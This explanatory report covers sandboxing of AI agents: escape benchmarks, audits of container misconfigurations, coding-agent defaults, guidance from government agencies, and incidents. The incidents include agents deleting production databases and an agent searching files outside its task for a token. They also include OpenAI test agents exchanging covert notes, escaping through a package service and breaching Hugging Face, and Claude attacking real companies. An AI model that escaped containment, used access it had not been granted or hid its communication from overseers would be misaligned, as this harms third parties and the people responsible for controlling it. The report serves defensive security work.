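Isolation can also save time, because an operator who trusts the sandbox can approve fewer actions by hand. Zhao used logs of 52 real programming sessions, with 28,087 tool calls, to calculate how often two setups would have required approval. A list of pre-approved commands would have produced 8,016 requests, and Aegis OS 315. At five seconds per request, the figure Zhao assumes in another test, an operator would spend about 11 hours on approvals with the list and 26 minutes with Aegis OS. Zhao didn't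 observe anyone using either setup. Without a sandbox, many operators would have to choose between full access and constant interruptions.

None of these researchers gave the same model a set of real jobs with and without isolation and compared how many it finished. Jing's 54 tasks come closest to the check that He and colleagues left out.

### How well the boundary itself holds

In most of these experiments, the attacks targeted files, keys and settings. Other testers have asked models directly to escape the sandbox. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents the results of SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues. Across 18 scenarios, advanced models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a Help Net Security article sponsored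 by the security company Escape, describes 63 runs by four models against eleven containers. At least one model escaped from each of the nine misconfigured containers, but none escaped from the two hardened ones. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, the security company Trail of Bits reports that a model specialised in security work escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not, in the time it had, from a Firecracker microVM.

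Weak settings don't contain current models that are trying to escape. The two hardened containers did, but the test was small. Even if all 63 runs had been against those two, a true escape rate of up to about 4.6% would be compatible with seeing no escapes, and most of the runs were probably against the other nine. The ordinary virtual machine failed, although it should have been the stronger kind of boundary. A virtual machine's security, like a container's, evidently depends on how it is built and maintained.

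These tests measure what models can do when told to escape. An agent that misreads a routine task is much less of a threat, so a hardened container may be enough for it but not for an agent that can find new software flaws. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges the task doesn't need. Wang and Zheng, whose own tool is lighter than a container, also recommend a microVM when potentially hostile users share a computer.

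## Audits of the access that agents are given in practice

In the small tests so far, current models have escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes but not from hardened ones. How well people are protected therefore depends on whether their agents run in a container and whether that container is hardened. Three audits from 2026 examined a personal agent, twelve security-testing agents and two commercial products. Most of these systems were closer to full access than to a constrained container.

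### A personal agent with its user's permissions

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of OpenClaw's runtime. OpenClaw runs as an ordinary program on its user's computer, and every part of the runtime has the permissions of the person who launches it. A bug in the part that loads add-ons or writes logs can therefore put the user's files and stored passwords at risk, sometimes without the model receiving any request it could refuse.

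The researchers collected the 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They excluded 130 because they couldn't trace the fix and 26 because there was no code their tools could scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common type of flaw, with 77 advisories, let someone bypass a check on what they were allowed to do.

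A high number of advisories partly reflects how many people are looking for flaws. A program with the same flaws but less scrutiny would have fewer advisories. All 446 flaws had fixes, so users who updated promptly were no longer exposed to them.

To find similar flaws in newer code, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote search rules based on the older advisories and ran them on OpenClaw's code from June 2026. Two scanning programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each by hand, and only 3 in each batch matched the weakness the rule described. This 12% rate can't be used to estimate the number of unknown flaws in the code, because the sample was spread across the rules, and the rules that produced the most warnings had no correct ones in it. A match also shows only that the code fits a pattern, not that an attacker could exploit it.

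### Containers with extra permissions

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Three had no operating-system sandbox, so their commands ran with full access. The other nine could use Docker containers, but the container was optional for three of them.

The researchers switched on every optional protection and assumed that the operator reset the containers after each job and replaced any default passwords. Many real operators are probably less careful. The researchers then acted as an attacker who controls the system under test and tries to reach the operator's computer through the agent. They reached it in some form in 10 of the 12 cases, and could run their own code on it in 8 (their summary table lists 9). Three of the ten had no sandbox, so the attack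 got past seven of the nine containers.

Eight of the nine had at least one container with permissions that Docker doesn't give by default:

| Extra permission | Number of agents | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change network settings | 7 | Separation of the container's network from others |
| Use of the host's own network | 3 | The same, and it exposes services that only the host should reach |
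| Access to the channel that controls Docker | 3 | Nearly everything, since Docker can start new containers with any access |
| A host folder of login keys, cluster credentials or agent settings | 3 | Confidentiality |
| System-call filter off, by itself or through privileged mode | 3 | Protection against kernel bugs |
| Fully privileged mode | 2 | Nearly everything |

Some of these permissions belong only to the container that holds the agent's controlling program, or only to a version for developers. Extra permissions didn't always make it possible to escape the container. One of the two agents whose containers prevented escape could change network settings.

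Every agent ran its commands as root inside the container. Pasquini and colleagues consider this mostly irrelevant unless the operator also makes another insecure choice, whereas Kubernetes' restricted policy requires a non-root user. Most operators in this sample would have combined root with another insecure choice.

They could also obtain secrets, such as the API keys that model use is billed to, from 11 of the 12 agents. The controlling program needs these keys and the part that runs commands doesn't, but many of the developers had put both in the same container. Seven agents had rules meant to block dangerous actions or forbidden targets. None of the rules worked, because the software applied them to the commands that the model proposed and not to what the container did.

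The researchers' method of misleading the agents worked nearly every time, even with models as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But penetration-testing agents routinely connect to hostile systems, and some of their tools need permissions that an agent for writing spreadsheets or web pages would never use. Such permissive containers could be much less common among ordinary agents.

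### Two commercial products

Companies' products usually go through stricter review than volunteers' projects. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial products whose code isn't public.

The first was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. Its shell accepted only a list of approved commands, which the developers had drawn from those that agents often used in benchmark tests. Some approved commands could start other programs, so the list didn't confine the agent. Once the testers had control of the container, they found that it could reach internal cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code.

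The second product let users build their own agents. Its code ran in a Kubernetes container with no limits on outgoing connections, little system-call filtering and access to sensitive resources on the host. The container also contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

When the testers asked this agent for code that would give an outsider control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. This is a single observation of an unnamed model from 2025, but it resembles what Järviniemi and colleagues later found with Mythos 5, which continued an attack that, when asked, it described as harmful. The product also had a tool builder that ran users' code without involving the model, so even a model that refused every unsafe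 request could not have stopped unsafe code from running there.

### Exposure and harm

In the terms of the 2024 experiment, these audits are mainly about execution, since they show that a harmful command would often have had the access it needed. They can't show how often attackers or mistakes lead these agents to issue such commands, or how much anyone has lost as a result.

Finding 10 of 12 tools vulnerable also doesn't mean that 83% of installations are vulnerable, because one tool may have a thousand times as many users as another. An audit of the software also doesn't show how people run it. A careful user may run an agent without a sandbox on a spare virtual machine, where full access endangers very little, and a careless one may switch off a good default. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many installations there are, how people have configured them,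 what attacks they face and what happens afterwards.

None of the three teams drew a random sample. They chose one heavily scrutinised agent, a set of popular tools in an unusually risky field, and two products from a team that tests software regularly. Testers who find nothing wrong may also be less likely to publish. The audits are good evidence that serious exposure exists, including in products that passed a company's own review, but weak evidence of how common it is.

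### Why developers loosen isolation

Much of the extra access arises because agents need the network to install packages and some programs write outside the project folder. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives package managers and tools for running cloud systems as examples of such programs, and recommends granting them access to the particular folder they need. But opening everything is quicker than finding out which folder or address is missing.

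An agent that has to publish a package or update a live service also needs credentials, and the easiest way to provide them is to mount the folder where the user keeps the keys. Pasquini and colleagues, like Anthropic, recommend a relay that holds the keys for the container. This works, but somebody has to build one for each service, while a mounted folder works immediately for all of them.

Tools that use containers are harder to sandbox. Programmers often build and test software in Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's documentation therefore suggests running Docker commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. Anthropic warns that letting the sandbox reach Docker's control channel instead would effectively give it access to the host. A microVM with its own copy of Docker avoids both problems but requires running another operating system.

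Two layers of isolation can also interfere with each other. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent, may fail to start inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises securing the container and switching off the inner sandbox. This is reasonable if the container is well configured, but copying the same setting to a laptop without a container would give the agent full access.

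Many penetration-testing tools build their own network packets, for example to identify a remote machine's operating system, and this requires privileges that agents' containers often lack. Pasquini and colleagues accept that need, but object that developers often granted more privileges than the tools required, and in some cases ran containers in fully privileged mode "for convenience".

Some developers believed that something else would protect them. Eykholt and colleagues asked the two product teams what security they had put in place. The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent was consenting to everything the agent then did. But users could hardly have given informed consent, because an attacker could put instructions in a report that were invisible on the page. The developers also relied on cloud systems that had safely hosted other applications,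 but the monitoring there didn't flag the agent's actions, because they came from a trusted internal service. The second product was meant for experiments, so its builders expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use.

Complicated settings also cause mistakes. OpenClaw has rules for the whole program, each agent, each session and each tool, with an order of precedence among them. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken a protection without realising it, and that an automatic check may miss the error because the rule is valid, even though it isn't what the user meant.

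### What coding agents allow by default

Most people probably keep many of a program's default settings, so these matter a lot. The defaults of Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, differ considerably. The table summarises their makers' documentation.

| Setup | What shell commands may change | Network | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, as installed | Whatever the user's account may change, subject to permission rules | The user's own connection | Everything the account can reach, once a rule or a person approves the command |
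| Claude Code, sandbox on | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | New addresses need approval | Most files on the computer, for reading; tools other than the shell |
| Codex on the user's computer | The project folder and temporary folders | Off | The project itself; local secrets, unless the user makes them unreadable |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Files in its own container | On during set-up, then off | The project itself; secrets during set-up |

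Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Until the user turns it on, the main protection is the permission system, which often depends on a person reading each request. Anthropic warns that people who approve requests all day start to pay less attention to them.

When enabled, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools follow permission rules instead, while local tool servers and hooks (commands that the program runs automatically at certain points) have the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work, and recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

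Some sandbox failures also reduce protection instead of stopping the program. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if required software is missing or the system is unsupported. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry without a prompt. Users can turn off both behaviours, which is advisable if they rely on the sandbox for security.

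Codex is stricter by default. It keeps the network off, limits changes to the project, and asks before going beyond either limit. Its protection for secrets is weaker, since according to OpenAI, users configure which files to block. A shell command can't easily send a secret out while the network is off, but that protection ends if the user later opens the network. Codex also offers a mode with no sandbox or approval requests, which OpenAI labels dangerous and doesn't recommend.

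The cloud version of Codex can allow package installation without leaving the network open while the agent works. During set-up, the container can download software and use the secrets that the user has supplied. Before the agent starts, the service removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. A malicious package could still misuse a secret during set-up, but with the default settings, a later prompt injection could not expose the secret or use the network.

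A sandbox that enforces all its rules can still leave a gap, because trusted programs outside it may act on files that an agent wrote inside it (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026). Their July report for the company Pillar Security, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describes seven such flaws or other ways across the boundary in four coding agents. The makers fixed five, and Google downgraded the two in its Antigravity tool as difficult to exploit. Codex now keeps a few sensitive folders read-only, even inside a project that the agent may otherwise change. This narrows the gap, but no list of folders can cover every program a developer might be running.

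### How practice compares with official guidance

Government advice has moved towards tighter limits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with American and other partner agencies and published in May 2026, urges organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong with an agent. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than using an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its summary of the same work, warned against excessively broad access to systems, data and tools.

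On 20 August, after several incidents with AI models, the NCSC followed this with interim advice. It called for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, with formal guidance still to come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that organisations should keep the ability to shut agents down.

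Marchand and colleagues cite NCSC advice to use a virtual machine at minimum, rather than relying on a container alone. The usual reason, given by the American research organisation MITRE in its advice to device designers, is that an operating system's kernel generally offers attackers more to target than a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines. By the NCSC's standard, the penetration-testing agents' Docker containers would have been too weak even without their extra permissions, unless the operator ran them inside a virtual machine. The local sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex would also fall short, since they share the host's kernel.

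That standard is demanding for someone fixing a typo on a laptop. Kubernetes' middle policy level, "baseline", is less strict, and is designed to prevent known ways of gaining privileges while letting ordinary containers run unchanged. It forbids privileged mode, the host's network, mounted host folders and any administrator power beyond a short list. All eight penetration-testing agents with extra permissions, which make up most of this sample, would fail it in at least one container.

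The restricted level has no rule on outgoing traffic, so even it wouldn't have fixed the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested. NVIDIA recommends in its own guidance that sandboxed processes open no network connection without manual approval, and suggests narrow lists of permitted addresses to reduce the number of approval requests.

OpenAI applies similar rules to its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a company policy that makes the sandbox mandatory, permits expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex's defaults are stricter about network access, because the product starts with the network off. The main difference is that individual users can change their settings to allow full access, which OpenAI's policy doesn't offer its staff.

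## Incidents with full access and with failed isolation

Incident reports describe actual damage rather than the potential damage that audits show, but they usually give less detail about the agent's permissions. In some of the clearest cases, an agent with broad permissions deleted the wrong thing, with no attacker or sandbox escape involved.

### Deletions by mistake

In December 2025, a Mac user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* on Reddit after asking Claude Code to clean up an old code project. The agent had run a command to delete three folders and the user's entire home folder, which on a Mac holds the user's documents, settings and stored passwords. Claude later identified the mistake from the log, in a reply that Willison (2025) quoted.

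The deletion damaged integrity and availability. A constrained container would have prevented nearly all of the damage, because the command would have deleted the container's home folder instead of the real one.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes a similar case on Linux from October 2025. The kernel refused thousands of deletions in system folders, but the developer lost every file the account owned. Docker sells sandboxes, so it has a reason to collect such stories, but these details fit how Linux permissions work.

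A container doesn't protect the folder the agent works in. Saw_Moe, a user of Google's Antigravity, reported on Google's developer forum that the agent had deleted all of a web application's source code while trying to remove one conflicting folder. Mounting the project in a container with write access would not have prevented this. A reply in the thread recommended git, but git normally stores earlier versions of files inside the project folder, so the user also needs a copy that the agent can't delete.

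In two cases from 2026, the damage was on rented cloud computers. In one, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that can build or destroy a whole cloud setup. Grigorev wanted a new website to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, an existing site that offers courses. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this. In the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the aim was to save money and calls the decision the "first mistake".

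Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup error on a new laptop. The error caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, so it destroyed the live system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev's post, reproduced in DeepakNess' *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, lists the losses as two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

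The other case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company Railway. According to Botcrawl, the agent had run into a credential problem in a test environment, searched files that weren't part of the task, and found an access token for Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that such tokens had broad permissions, that Railway required no confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, although PocketOS eventually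 recovered the data.

Both deletions damaged integrity and availability, but a container would probably have helped PocketOS much more than Grigorev. The agent at PocketOS didn't need the token it found. A container with only the task's files would have kept the token out of reach, unless the token was in the same mounted folder as those files. A network allowlist without Railway would also have blocked the request.

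Grigorev's agent needed access to the cloud account to do its job, so a container would have had to let its requests through. Narrower credentials would have been more useful, because an agent with permission to manage only the new site couldn't have destroyed the old one. CoSAI recommends tying every agent action to a particular identity, action, resource and condition.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

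In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in isolated containers without direct internet access. To install software, they could contact an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service that fetched it from outside.

In *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the incident to training in May, when some agents had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. They began leaving notes for one another in the package service, which they could all access through a shared credential. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

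In late June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call responders advised staff that they didn't need to stop it. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new work. It resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

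On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but they had to leave the package service reachable, and that service could connect to the internet. The agent then reached the internet through the service, using a previously unknown flaw.

The agents then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for answers to their test. They used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public and exploited flaws in the company's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters of machines. They created new containers in two of the clusters, including at least one privileged container with the host's file system mounted.

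| Property | Outside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Hugging Face's production credentials, limited internal data, parts of private datasets and four private code repositories | Access tokens for cloud services, including one that stores secrets |
| Integrity | Agents' code ran on 41 production workers; agents created containers and changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a release | Agents created administrator accounts and replaced a trusted container image in the package service |
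| Availability | No outage in OpenAI's account | The package service went down on 4 July |

The outage was a side effect of heavy use, and OpenAI reports no harm to its customers' data or products. It also found no sign that any other job had run the replaced container image.

Some of OpenAI's own choices made it easier for the agents to break its isolation. The shared credential let supposedly separate agents exchange information. On 19 July, agents also escaped a container and gained root access to the host machine through a kernel flaw that was already public. A kernel update would have closed that route, but no update existed for the unknown flaws in the package service.

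The test also encouraged agents to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were more likely to take part in the exchange when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

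OpenAI had left out the filters that block hacking, the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products, so the incident doesn't show what those safeguards would have stopped. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that its product's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

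These results are encouraging, but a hundredfold drop in attempts doesn't necessarily mean a hundredfold drop in breaches. The agents shared what they found, so one agent that got through could help all the others. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they didn't do after the alert in June.

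### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

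All three incidents took place in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. The path to the internet was open from the start, so nobody had broken the isolation.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the agent then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded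 that the company was real.

Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes breaking out of containment from breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents did both. Anthropic's agents broke into other systems without needing to break out, and a closed network would probably have been enough to protect those systems. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its new rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, call for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. Under these rules, the only outside connection should be to the model, access keys should be stored outside the sandbox, and someone should check this configuration before every test.

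BTW Media warns against reading Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs as a tiny failure rate. The runs differed in model, task and configuration, and the total describes how much Anthropic searched. The incidents involved six runs, or about 0.004% of the total. The UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left the internet open in a hard exercise, found attacks on outsiders in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. To calculate a comparable rate, Anthropic would need to count only runs with both an open connection and a task likely to send the agent looking outside.

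The first search missed one incident, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for outside investigators. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop. By September, it had changed its explanation, concluding that its models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated. When researchers reran the research model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

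### What different readers conclude

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. If two controls each fail against one attack in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail against only one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 if the same flaw defeats both. OpenAI's network controls depended on the package service being secure, so they added little protection once agents controlled it. The company now requires virtual machines for high-risk work and restricts the network both at the sandbox and across the cluster. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) repeats Trail of Bits' warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough.

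Others found the breach less surprising. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have made this kind of escape with suitable software around it. On this view, people were shocked because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. The unpatched kernel supports this view, but the previously unknown flaws that agents found in the package service suggest that the models' abilities mattered too. The Foundation for American Innovation regards the incident as a "normal accident", the kind people should expect from complicated systems. It would even welcome such an accident if it led people to prepare for deliberate attacks.

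In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for not acting when a team saw an agent posting notes in May, and for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing the kernel. But some of Green's argument would apply even to a well-run sandbox. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store, and that these changed what the recipients did. If personal agents can pass on instructions in the same way through email or shared documents, they have the two things a worm needs to spread, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that forwards it.

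In the *AgentWorm* experiment, running all tools in a container stopped the attack from spreading to other agents, which is some evidence that containers can help here. But that attack also tried to make a lasting change to the agent's settings, which the container blocked. A worm that exists only in messages might not need such a change, and an operator can't block all messages without making a personal agent useless. Green noted that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but knew of no such worm outside tests.

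Isolation can still be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Willison agrees with another security researcher, Johann Rehberger, that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. The deletions on personal computers also support this view, even though no attacker was involved.

### Limits of incident evidence

The public learns about only some incidents, and often by chance. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its own agents after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI apparently knew about it for months before it became public.

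Docker recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live environment in December 2025 and caused a thirteen-hour outage. Amazon instead blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool or person could have caused the same problem. Both accounts may be partly right, since a role with fewer permissions would also have limited the agent.

Nobody counts the harm that isolation prevents. If a container blocks a mistaken deletion, the user sees an error message and has no reason to write about it. OpenAI's account includes a few blocked attempts only because investigators were reconstructing a larger failure. For example, a GPT-5.6 agent used one Hugging Face server's credentials to try to read the cluster's stored secrets, and the system blocked the attempt. Without a count of such cases, incidents can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how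 often containers fail or how much they help.

The laboratories' tests also combined conditions that an agent fixing a website will rarely face together. The models were told to hack something and ran without the usual safeguards, and some of their tasks may have had no permitted solution. The accidental deletions are better evidence about ordinary use because they involved released products doing everyday work, but people are more likely to publicise the loss of a database than a minor loss.

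An agent's own explanation of an incident is weak evidence too. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane called this a confession. The list may correctly describe what the agent did, but a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what led to the action. Anthropic has since said that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude said.
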